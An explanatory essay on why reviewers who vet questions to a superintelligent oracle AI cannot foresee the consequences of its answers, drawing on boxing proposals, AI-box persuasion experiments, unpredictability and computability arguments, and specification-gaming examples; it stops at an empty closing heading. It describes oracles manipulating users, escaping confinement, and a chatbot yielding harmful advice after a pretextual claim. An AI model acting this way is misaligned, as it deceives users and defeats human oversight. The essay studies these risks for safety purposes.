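# Why reviewers of questions to a superintelligent oracle cannot foresee the consequences of its answers

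## What an oracle is and what a question panel must judge

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that affects the world only through its answers. People ask it questions and decide what to do with the replies. AI safety researchers have debated the design since at least 2008, mostly as a way to use a machine far more capable than its makers without letting it act for itself. The *Oracle AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosted much of the debate, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The main analysis, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012, in *Minds and Machines*), concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

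One proposed safeguard is a question panel, or panel, a group of people who decide whether a question may go to the oracle before anyone asks it. The panel reads the question, but it must judge the consequences of an answer that doesn't exist yet.

### Superintelligence and the appeal of an oracle

The proposal matters most for a superintelligence, meaning a system that far outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists a pocket calculator as a narrow oracle, but a calculator outperforms people only at arithmetic, and questions put to it don't need a panel's approval. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the bar well above the best individual human. It reserves the term for a system that reliably does better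 than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time. One reply from such a system could contain more work than a research field completes in a decade.

Bostrom's book compares the oracle with two other designs, which Grace summarizes. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign pursues long-range aims without waiting for orders. The oracle looks like the safest of the three because it hands over a blueprint where a genie would start building, so people can still decline to build. Stuart Armstrong adds in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 article, that rival political and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to carry their own values, but they would all want an oracle to stay confined and answer accurately. An oracle therefore needs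 a much smaller specification.

Physical confinement is also fairly well understood. Armstrong suggests a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) inside a concrete bunker, with explosives around it. None of these measures controls the text of an answer. Genewein and colleagues point out that a question-answering system that interacts with a persistent world is still an agent whose actions consist of text.

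### The 2012 proposals for vetting questions

If an oracle can affect the world only through its answers, its operators can restrict the form of the answers or the questions people ask. Armstrong considers an oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would slow down any attempt to persuade its users. But Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom point out that limits on output help little if the questions are dangerous. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one item among about a million, so a person who asks twenty well-chosen questions about candidate weapon designs can end up with a design.

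This is why the other restriction is on what people may ask. The 2012 article contains proposals for restricting questions, and they remain the natural starting point for anyone designing a panel.

The paper favours narrow questions over broad ones because their answer sets are small enough for a reviewer to go through. A question's answer set is all the answers that the rules permit an oracle to give to it. A reviewer can go through the answer set of "Is this bridge design stable in a wind of 150 kilometres per hour?" in a minute, but nobody could list all the permitted answers to "How should we improve our bridges?"

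They also distinguish between prediction questions, of the form "What would happen if...?", and problem questions, of the form "How can we achieve...?" In a prediction question the people asking supply the course of action and the oracle supplies its outcome. In a problem question they name the outcome and leave the course of action to the oracle. The panel that reviews a prediction question therefore has the plan in front of it, whereas the panel that reviews a problem question is approving a plan it has not seen. (This does not make every prediction harmless. People react to forecasts, and their reactions are among the consequences.)

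Two other proposals are for the operators to publish the list of questions in advance, so that outsiders can object, and to require approval by a nine-tenths vote. The article also considers a clause that has the oracle censor its own answers. It favors questions whose answers people can check and understand, and whose consequences they can undo if acting on the answers turns out to be a mistake.

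A panel can judge two of these criteria, narrowness and grammatical form, by reading the question. Whether people will understand the answer, or be able to reverse its consequences, depends on the answer itself, which the oracle has not yet written. The type of question still gives some indication; for example, mathematicians can check a formal proof whatever its content.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom list "How can we cure cancer?" among the questions to which few people would object. It is a problem question and a very broad one, so it falls into the riskier category under both of their distinctions. Yet it would very likely pass a vote that required nine-tenths approval, because voters respond to the aim that a question states. Curing cancer is an excellent aim, but voters would approve the question without knowing what method the oracle would propose.

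What counted as a safe question was still unsettled in January 2012, when the Future of Humanity Institute, the authors' research group at Oxford, asked LessWrong readers for suggestions. Its post, titled *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, invited them to interpret the question as narrowly or broadly as they liked.

### From question to harm

It helps to write out what the panel has to estimate. Call the question *q*. The oracle returns an answer *a*. People then put the answer to some use *u*: they carry it out, publish it, sell it, misread it, or leave it in a drawer. The answer and the use together lead to some amount of harm *H*. The chain runs from *q* to *a* to *u* to *H*, and the expected harm of letting the question through is

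$$E[H \mid q] = \sum_{a}\sum_{u} P(a \mid q)\, P(u \mid a)\, H(a,u)$$

To calculate the expected harm of a question, we consider every answer the oracle might give and every use people might make of it. For each combination, we multiply the probability of the answer given the question, the probability of the use given the answer, and the harm that the two would do together. We then add up the products.

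*P(a | q)* is the probability that the oracle gives answer *a* to question *q*. A particular oracle may have only one answer it would give, and the probabilities then describe only the panel's ignorance of which one. *P(u | a)*, the probability that answer *a* is put to use *u*, depends on people and institutions, including people the panel has never met. *H(a,u)* is the harm from that answer in that use, averaged over everything else uncertain about the world. For simplicity, the formula assumes that the question affects the use only through the answer. It also omits benefits. A real panel would weigh these against the harm and also count what is lost by refusing a question, but it would need the same unknown answers to estimate either.

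The panel observes only *q* among the quantities in the chain. It must estimate everything to the right of the equals sign, and the estimates are nested because predicting how people will use an answer requires some idea of what it contains.

Overlooking one possible answer can greatly change a panel's estimate of a question's harm. Suppose that 99 of every 100 answers a question might produce are harmless, and that the other would kill 10,000 people if carried out, which would happen half the time. The expected harm is 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000, or 50 deaths. A panel that never thinks of the harmful answer will estimate zero, even if its members are careful, well informed and unanimous, and have read the same question as someone who estimates 50.

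Reviewers who could see the answer would have an easier job, because *a* would be known. The sum over answers would shrink to a single term, and they would only have to estimate the uses and their harms. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check at this later point, after the answer is produced but before it is released. Its proposed system, the Scientist AI, is a present-day system similar to the oracle that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Before the system releases this probability, a guardrail compares how likely specified harms are if it releases the answer with how likely they are if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if the difference exceeds a threshold. The predictor itself does this check. A human reviewer doing it would have to be the first to read the answer, and reading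 some answers already counts as using them.

### Three ways an answer can do harm

An answer may be false or manipulative, and a manipulative answer can steer its readers badly without containing a false sentence. Armstrong worries about brilliant technology with hidden "poison pills", and about plain persuasion. As evidence for the latter, he cites experiments in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and tried to persuade people playing its gatekeeper to let him out. The gatekeepers stood to gain ten dollars by refusing, but he succeeded in three attempts out of five. Five conversations between humans are thin evidence about machines, but they suggest that even determined gatekeepers can be persuaded. An oracle can also have an incentive to manipulate people without having escape as a goal. Genewein and colleagues note that a system whose sole goal is to minimize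 its future prediction error has an implicit incentive to manipulate its users into asking questions with more predictable answers. A panel cannot detect any of these problems from the wording of a question, because they come from the oracle.

Suppose the oracle is honest, which Bengio and colleagues take to mean that its outputs are calibrated and do not depend on any preference about what they will bring about. An honest oracle can still be wrong, but it does not choose its answers to steer people. Two kinds of harm can still occur even when the whole answer is true.

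An honest oracle can return a plan that works but has bad side effects. When users carry out an answer, a side effect is any result that the question neither asked for nor ruled out. A true answer to "How can we achieve X?" only has to be a procedure that achieves X. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks whether the oracle thinks about the consequences of its answers, and whether it cares about those consequences as its users do, so that it would warn them if they were about to lose something they value. Unless it does both, the users must spot the side effects themselves, even though by assumption they could not have devised the plan. Yudkowsky compares them to people casting spells that they could not have written.

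Reviewers could ask the oracle to describe what the plan would lead to. Grace raises a problem with such previews when discussing genies, and it applies equally to oracles. The future is too large to describe in full, so the machine must summarize, and its summary will include the detail that ruins the outcome only if the machine has some idea that people would mind. In the formula, this kind of harm is part of *H(a,u)*, where *u* is simply doing what the answer recommends.

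Other answers are true and dangerous to know. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sets aside the harm that false information does. His example of hazardous data is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. He argues that a general idea can be enough if a suitably prepared person can work out the details. The danger here depends on *P(u | a)*, since the same text may reach people with very different purposes. In the crudest case, described in a comment beneath Yudkowsky's essay, someone asks an oracle, even a friendly one, how to take over the world and gets an answer that works.

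Few panels would approve that question. Requests that state a respectable purpose are harder to judge, because anyone can claim one. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, report that the chatbot Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy, but listed some for a user who claimed to fear such treatment and wanted to prepare.

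They go on to prove that the problem can be unavoidable. Their model has a defender and an attacker with exactly opposed interests, each of whom may be unable to work out the best strategy alone. An oracle tries to help the defender, but its advice is public because it cannot tell the two apart. No one in the model lies. If the advice always enables the defender to find her best strategy, it also always enables the attacker to find his, since he can derive his from hers by doing little more than solving a set of linear equations. The theorem covers nearly all two-player games of pure conflict, assuming the attacker can compute anything the defender can.

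In a more hopeful example from the same paper, Mattsson and colleagues construct a game with four possible states of the world, which the oracle knows and the players do not. If the oracle always announces the state, the defender's expected payoff is 1/2, the same as with no oracle. If it announces the state in two of the four cases and gives a single uninformative message in the other two, her expected payoff rises to 3/4. The question is "What is the state?" both times, and the defender's gain depends entirely on how much the answer reveals.

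## Why the question does not reveal what the answer will say

A panel first has to estimate *P(a | q)*, the probability that the oracle will give a particular answer to the question under review. It needs to know only roughly how likely the harmful answers are. Several arguments from chess, logic, the philosophy of history and the theory of computation suggest that nobody could estimate this probability for a superintelligence, but most of them are about predicting an answer exactly, which the panel doesn't need to do.

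### Deep Blue and Vingean uncertainty

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, once tried to write a story about superhuman intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To work out what such a character would do, an author would have to be as clever as the character.

The same problem arises with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, explains that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so in building it they gave up the ability to know its moves in advance. They still knew it would try to win, and anyone about to play against it could predict that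 it would probably succeed. Vingean uncertainty means being unable to predict a more capable agent's exact choices while still being able to predict something about their results.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines riding to the airport through a city he does not know, with a friend driving. He cannot predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but he can predict long in advance that it will end up at the airport. To predict this, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the streets.

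A panel that believes an oracle is honest and competent can similarly predict that its answer will probably be correct. If someone asks for a way to desalinate seawater at a tenth of today's cost, the panel can expect a method that works at that price. But this prediction covers only what the question asked for. A spectator who is certain that Deep Blue will win doesn't know whether its queen will survive the game. In chess this doesn't matter, because only the result counts. Outside chess, people care about many things that they didn't mention in the question, and the panel can predict little about what will happen to those things, even if it expects a correct answer.

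A thought experiment in the Arbital entry also raises a problem for the panel's arithmetic. Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. If there are 20 legal moves, giving each of them 5 percent is certain to be well calibrated, meaning that over many turns the moves given a 5 percent chance occur 5 percent of the time. Another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using exactly the spectator's probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but RandomBlue is easier to beat. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while a surprising move from Deep Blue is probably better than the move the spectator thought was best, because Deep Blue chose it after rating it above all the others.

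The formula for expected harm treats the harm from each answer, *H(a,u)*, as something the panel can work out from the answer and its use. That would require tracing every consequence, which panel members can't do, so for them the oracle's choice of an answer is further evidence about what the answer will do. Suppose a member imagines the reply "give patients this common food dye" to a question about curing cancer. As far as the member knows, the dye is useless as a treatment and the reply would have little effect. But if the oracle gave that reply, the dye would probably work, and the member would have to revise the estimate of its effects. A panel could therefore have well-calibrated probabilities for the answers and still get the expected harm wrong, because it estimated the harm from each answer without the evidence that the oracle chose it.

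### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the chess argument into a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
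5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

The argument works if step 1 refers to all of the superintelligence's decisions. Someone who could predict only some of them could copy only those, and step 3 would no longer follow. For example, a person who correctly predicted 95 of an oracle's next 100 answers would still fall short of it on the other five, without contradiction. So the proof establishes that anyone who tries to predict a superintelligence will fail somewhere, but not where or how often. Almost anyone can predict some of a superintelligent oracle's answers, such as its answer to "What is two plus two?"

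It also applies only to what people can predict unaided. A weak chess player with an exact copy of Deep Blue could predict the original's moves by running the copy, but would be no better at chess without it.

Yampolskiy denies that anyone can "precisely and consistently predict" an intelligent system's specific actions, but accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system, though he offers no measurements to support this.

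He also surveys what other writers think remains predictable. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thought its creators' values might largely determine what it did there. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, grids of cells that update by simple rules. Some are so irregular that one must run them step by step to find their exact state, but Israeli and Goldenfeld could predict their large-scale behavior without the small-scale details.

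This last finding comes closest to what a panel needs, since whether an answer is dangerous is a large-scale fact about it. But Israeli and Goldenfeld knew the rules of their automata. They showed that some automata have simple summaries, which does not show that an oracle's answers have equally simple ones that someone could work out from the question.

Unpredictable outputs can still be safe. Deep Blue's moves were unpredictable, but they were all safe because no legal chess move can injure anyone. An oracle's unpredictable answers would also be safe if its operators restricted it to a set of harmless replies. The proof therefore does not imply Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible.

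### Popper on future knowledge

Yampolskiy's proof does not rule out that the panel can predict the answer to the one question in front of it, but an older argument makes this less likely. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper set out to refute historicism, by which he meant theories, such as Marx's, that claim to find laws of historical development and predict what comes next. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict this growth by scientific methods. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, and that there can be no theoretical science of history to match theoretical physics.

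The argument depends mainly on the premise that we cannot predict future knowledge. Popper found this premise convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow" (quoted in the blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*). The essay's example is the internet. Anyone who had clearly understood in 1957 what it would be and how it would work would already have made the discovery. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of the economist Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the population trends and limited resources of his day. Malthus could not take into account what people would later learn about growing food.

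The argument also applies to the panel, because a panel that knew the oracle's answer would not need to ask. People will mostly consult an oracle about things that nobody can work out, so the questions that reach a panel are the ones whose answers are hardest to foresee. Someone who could predict 95 answers in 100 across all questions would probably do much worse on these.

Popper admitted that finding the premise convincing did not prove it. He claimed to have a formal proof, published in 1982 in *The Open Universe*, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. That proof would not settle the matter here, because the panel is trying to predict the oracle's results, not its own. Popper's conclusion also rules out predicting history only insofar as it depends on new knowledge. Economists, for example, can still predict that certain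 developments will follow under certain conditions.

People often know the form, topic or rough size of an answer before they ask for it. A surveyor who wants the height of a mountain to the nearest centimeter may already know it to the nearest meter, and the missing digits are unlikely to alarm a panel. With a yes-or-no question, people already know both possible answers, so a panel can consider what would follow from each without knowing which is correct.

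But knowing the form of an answer does not guarantee good probabilities. In the 3SUM problem, a computer has to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Straightforward methods take time that grows with the square of the list's length, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. They made a similar assumption, with an exponent of 3, about all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), which means finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. Researchers relied on these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too. One paper's title states that a standard way of comparing tree diagrams cannot be done in strongly subcubic time "(unless APSP can)".

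*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) presented algorithms for 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) whose running times have exponents below 2 and 3, respectively, overturning the assumptions that no such algorithms exist. A panel of specialists reviewing the question "Can 3SUM be solved in truly subquadratic time?" a year earlier would have known that the answer was either yes or no, but would probably still have bet on no.

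### Strategies that people cannot imagine

For an open question, the panel does not have a complete list of possible answers and may be unable to compile one. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* treats superior intelligence as the classic cause, but not the only one. A system that is less capable than a person overall may search a range of options that people handle badly. Many anecdotes about algorithms that found bizarre solutions fit this description, so a panel could face this problem well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

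A careful panel could set aside some probability, say 10 percent, for answers it has failed to imagine. But to use this figure in the formula, the panel would have to multiply it by the harm those answers would do, and it has no obvious way to estimate the harm from answers it cannot describe.

In the strong form of cognitive uncontainability, people would not recognize a strategy as good even if they saw it. Suppose somebody in the tenth century wants to cool a house. He might think of building it somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but he would not think of an air conditioner. Even if he saw an exact blueprint of one, he would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything, because he doesn't know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

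A tenth-century panel reviewing the question "How can we cool our houses?" would therefore leave the air conditioner off its list of possible answers. Even after seeing the blueprint, the panel would probably dismiss the machine as useless, and it certainly could not warn anyone that some refrigerants would damage the ozone layer. Postponing the review until the answer exists would therefore not be enough to foresee its consequences.

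The tenth-century householder lacks certain facts that a patient visitor could teach him, so an explanation might be enough for him to understand. The example gives no reason to think that some strategies would be impossible for people to understand even after a full explanation, which would be a much stronger claim.

It is hard to say how often a panel today would be in the householder's position. Yampolskiy quotes arguments for and against strong uncontainability. On one side, human psychology is complicated and only partly understood, and people keep discovering surprising ways to exploit it. People in the tenth century also failed to anticipate the twentieth, though they had the same kind of brain as people born later, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to have found all the true laws of nature. On the other side, people know some domains very well. No agent,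 however clever, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no signs of alien civilizations, is also weak evidence against some surprises in physics, because the absence of aliens would be even harder to explain if travel faster than light were possible.

The comparison between centuries has some force, but much of what the twentieth century knew came from experiments, which an oracle that only answers questions cannot run. It would have to make its discoveries from data that people already have. This makes it less plausible that an oracle would quickly overturn chemistry. It is a weaker objection to the idea that an oracle could discover a new way to persuade people, because there is an enormous written record of people persuading each other.

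The clearest exception is a domain simple and closed enough for people to search completely. People can play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) perfectly, so even a perfect machine can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. A panel reviewing the question "What is the best move in this position?" could work out the best moves for itself. Chess is also a closed game, but nobody can follow each of White's 20 possible opening moves to the end, so a panel could list those moves without being able to judge them.

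The exception also holds only while the machine can do nothing except play. Arbital describes a noughts-and-crosses program that uses its transistors as a radio, reaches the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Its options would then include everything people can do for money. An oracle that may answer a question about noughts and crosses with a paragraph of text is also outside the simple domain, because a person will read the text.

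### What computability theory rules out

The most formal argument comes from computability theory, which studies what problems a computer program can solve at all. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses it to predict whether the second program itself will stop, and then does the opposite. The second program would run forever if the prediction was "stops" and stop if the prediction was "runs forever", so the prediction would be wrong either way.

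Now suppose that somebody has written a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that always decides correctly whether program *R*, run on input *D*, will harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program *T* and input *I*. It first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where this cannot affect anyone. If *T* stops, HaltHarm goes on to perform an operation that harms people. If *T* never stops, HaltHarm never gets that far. It follows that

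$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ halts on } I$$

Anyone who had the function Harm could therefore use it to solve the halting problem, which nobody can solve, so Harm cannot exist. To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any program on any input and can perform at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no algorithm can contain it with complete certainty.

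The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It objects that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while people are interested in particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras's theorem. CSER adds that engineers could design a superintelligence not to run arbitrary programs.

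Alfonseca and colleagues accept that some programs are predictable even though not all are. But they think a machine that is to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change cannot stay within the narrow classes of program that existing methods can verify. That may be right, but it is a judgment about what a useful machine requires, and the theorem does not support it.

The result has even less force for a panel with one question to decide, because undecidability is a property of infinite collections of cases. For any single case, either a program that always prints "harmful" or one that always prints "harmless" gives the correct verdict. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a version of this for AI agents that run programs as tools. They show that no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether a certain kind of agent will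 run a dangerous program. Yet for the inputs below any given length, a table of all the correct verdicts exists, although no algorithm can produce the table for every length. The panel has to find out which verdict is correct for its question, and the theorem does not measure how hard that is.

Even when a model's behavior can be checked, doing so may be very hard. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out that if a model always stops and its inputs are *L* bits long, one can check its behavior by trying all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs. For inputs of 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of text, this takes more than 10<sup>30</sup> trials. They recommend building systems from parts already proved safe, so that nobody has to judge an arbitrary system. The eBPF verifier, which controls what extensions may run in the core of an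 operating system, already works on a related principle. It admits only programs it can prove safe, and so rejects some safe ones.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) measured how often the hard cases turn up by chance. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and ran each for a limited number of steps to look for a forbidden operation. About 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs of 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2 percent, 16 steps missed 2.9 percent, and 32 steps missed 0.2 percent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

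The results were very different for programs designed to defeat the test. Pérez-Acle tested each of eight checkers on a program that ran the checker on the program's own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted, within a fixed number of steps. The only checker that was right was the one that ran the program for the full number of steps. The other seven took shortcuts and were wrong every time. He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical".

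His percentages do not apply to an oracle's answers, which are not random strings of instructions. An honest oracle does not design its answers to fool reviewers, but an answer could still be a hard case by accident. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproven, is true. His test of a million steps checked every even number up to 2,000,004 and found no counterexample, but this doesn't prove that the program is safe.

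Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people run billions of programs every day without proof that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but accept that approximate methods might bring the error rate close to zero. A panel that works with expected harm can tolerate some error if the harm from a mistake is not too large.

More fundamentally, these theorems are about checkers who have information that the panel lacks. Pérez-Acle's checkers can read the program, know exactly which operation is forbidden and may take as long as they like. They fail because of the amount of computation required. A question panel has no program or plan to read, so it would lack the information it needs even if every program were easy to check. CSER rejects the claim that prediction is impossible in principle, but still warns that the unintended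 consequences of complex programs are a great potential source of risk.

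## How a harmless question can produce a harmful plan

When a panel approves the question "How can we cure cancer?", it approves an aim, but the oracle will answer with a plan. That plan has to settle many things the question doesn't mention, such as what to give the patients, how much, who will manufacture it and what will happen to the waste. A treatment could work exactly as the oracle describes and still leave every patient sterile, because nobody asked for one that preserves fertility.

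### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines the Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine inside that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner uses a wheelchair and cannot go into a burning building to rescue his mother. He shows the pump a photograph of her and sets it to favor futures in which she is farther from the center of the building. The gas main explodes, and the blast throws her body high into the air.

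The pump compares possible futures only by the mother's distance from the building's center. Its owner left out her life, her health and everything else he cared about, so the pump can harm her without having a mind or any ill will toward him. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. He could keep adding exclusions, but each would rule out only one kind of bad outcome.

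Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." This claim is too strong for narrow questions, but it is more convincing for questions that ask how to solve a problem when there are more possible plans than anyone can list.

People rarely notice how much they leave out, because the helpers they are used to would never consider the worst plans. It wouldn't occur to a human rescuer to blow up the building. The web page *value is complex and fragile* points out that a complete list of what not to do when making a cake would have to rule out squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas, and would never end. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who draft contracts, since both must turn what they want into terms that someone or something else can act on. A builder whose contract doesn't mention the neighbors' driveway will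 usually keep it clear anyway. The client relies on this without thinking, and a panel may rely on an oracle in the same way.

Yudkowsky also describes a real case in which experts overlooked an unpleasant solution because they thought only of solutions they would have used themselves. Some early biologists, including V. C. Wynne-Edwards, thought natural selection could favor groups that kept their numbers low, and that individuals in these groups would therefore hold back from breeding. When experimenters selected for small groups in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. This makes sense in hindsight, because an animal that eats others' young keeps the group small and still has offspring of its own.

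Yudkowsky picked this one case because the prediction failed, so we can't infer from it how often such predictions fail. But these biologists were in much the same position as a panel of reviewers. They knew what the process would select for and still failed to predict what it would produce, even though natural selection has no intelligence.

### Yudkowsky's objections to oracles as planners

An oracle only answers questions, but Yudkowsky argues in *Dreams of Friendliness* that it still needs goals and is still comparable to the Outcome Pump. It has to pick its answer out of all possible responses, and to do this well on hard problems it must choose what to find out and which lines of thought to pursue. He argues that this is a powerful search for something, whatever we call it. People overlook the search because answering questions feels effortless to them. Someone who says that it is 7:30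 doesn't notice wanting anything, but the answer depended on a well-made watch and on skills that took years to learn.

Yudkowsky also points out that people who reason about such a machine tend to picture one normal course of events. This is good enough for routine tasks like boiling a kettle. A panel member imagining the oracle's answer to the cancer question will probably picture a new drug, followed by a clinical trial, because that is how cancer treatments normally arrive.

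Users could still avoid harmful plans if the oracle weighed consequences as they do and left out plans they would hate. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that someone could build such an oracle, but he thinks it would be as hard as building an AI that people could trust to act by itself. An oracle that could correctly answer "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" would already need to fully understand what the right thing is. He also asks why the oracle would need human questioners if it knew what they ought to ask.

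Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more optimistic. In 2012 he proposed a distinction between tools and agents, which *Tools versus agents* summarizes. Both calculate which action would most increase some chosen quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it to the user, along with its likely results and some alternatives. His standard example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user.

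In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky treated the proposed tool as a planning oracle and disputed that choosing this design would make his institute's research on AI goals a waste. Part of Karnofsky's case still seems right. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and returns two plans, one to kill all humans and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone who read both plans before acting would reject the first.

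But this safeguard works only if someone sees the harm in the plan. The harm in "Kill all humans" is easy to see because it is the whole plan. If a manufacturing step on page 900 releases a compound that slowly destroys soil bacteria, readers may be no more able to see the danger than the tenth-century panel was to see the danger of refrigerants.

### Why the best-scoring plan tends to be extreme

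The gaps in a question matter more because a powerful search may fill them with extreme choices rather than ordinary ones. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* explains why. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, and using pictures of smiling people to teach them what a smile was. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. The AI would get the most smiles by making each one as small as possible, so the size of a smile, which nobody had thought to specify, would go to an extreme.

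Arbital credits the AI researcher Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push all the unconstrained features to extreme values. This is worse than ordinary ambiguity, because an AI that picked at random from everything that might count as a smile might produce an odd result, but the result would have no particular tendency to be extreme.

Suppose the oracle ranks plans for the cancer question according to how few people would die of cancer over the next 20 years. A higher dose of a drug may kill more tumor cells, and the ranking does not penalize a dose high enough to kill patients too, because a patient killed by the treatment does not count as a cancer death.

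A simple inequality makes the point more precise. Let *A* be the set of all plans, let *B* be the smaller set of plans that people would accept if they fully understood them, and let *f* be the score on the stated aim. Then

$$\max_{p \in A} f(p) \;\geq\; \max_{p \in B} f(p)$$

The larger set contains every acceptable plan, so its best plan scores at least as well as the best acceptable one. If any unacceptable plan scores higher than all the acceptable ones, the oracle will return an unacceptable plan. Whether such a plan exists depends on the question. It probably doesn't for a question about the shortest proof of a theorem, but it easily could in medicine, where a stronger treatment often does more damage.

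*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) studies a related problem mathematically. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. The paper derives conditions under which optimizing any such incomplete objective eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off, wherever they start. Under weaker conditions, people can benefit from the machine despite the omissions. An incomplete question is therefore not always dangerous, but a panel would need to know which conditions apply to its own question.

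A question can also go wrong by naming a means in place of an end. People want to shrink tumors mostly because they want to live longer, but "How can we shrink tumors as fast as possible?" mentions only the tumors. Human choices reflect both what people want for its own sake and what they want for the sake of something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which a machine that learns its objective from such choices becomes severely misaligned if it confuses the two even slightly.

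Adding conditions to the question helps less than one might expect. Arbital illustrates this with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broom told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop. If a machine has the same task and its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it can build other machines that flood the workshop. If the owner says that four buckets are enough and gives no reward for more, the machine may still keep pouring to raise the probability that the cauldron is full from 99.9 percent to 99.99 percent.

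These are thought experiments, and Arbital lists two assumptions behind them: a capable search doesn't automatically favor what people meant, and human values are too complicated to write down in full. If either is false, the argument fails. The first is more open to question, since it depends on how engineers build the oracle. The second is hard to doubt after trying to write out everything one would want from a cure for cancer.

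### A toy model of the cancer question

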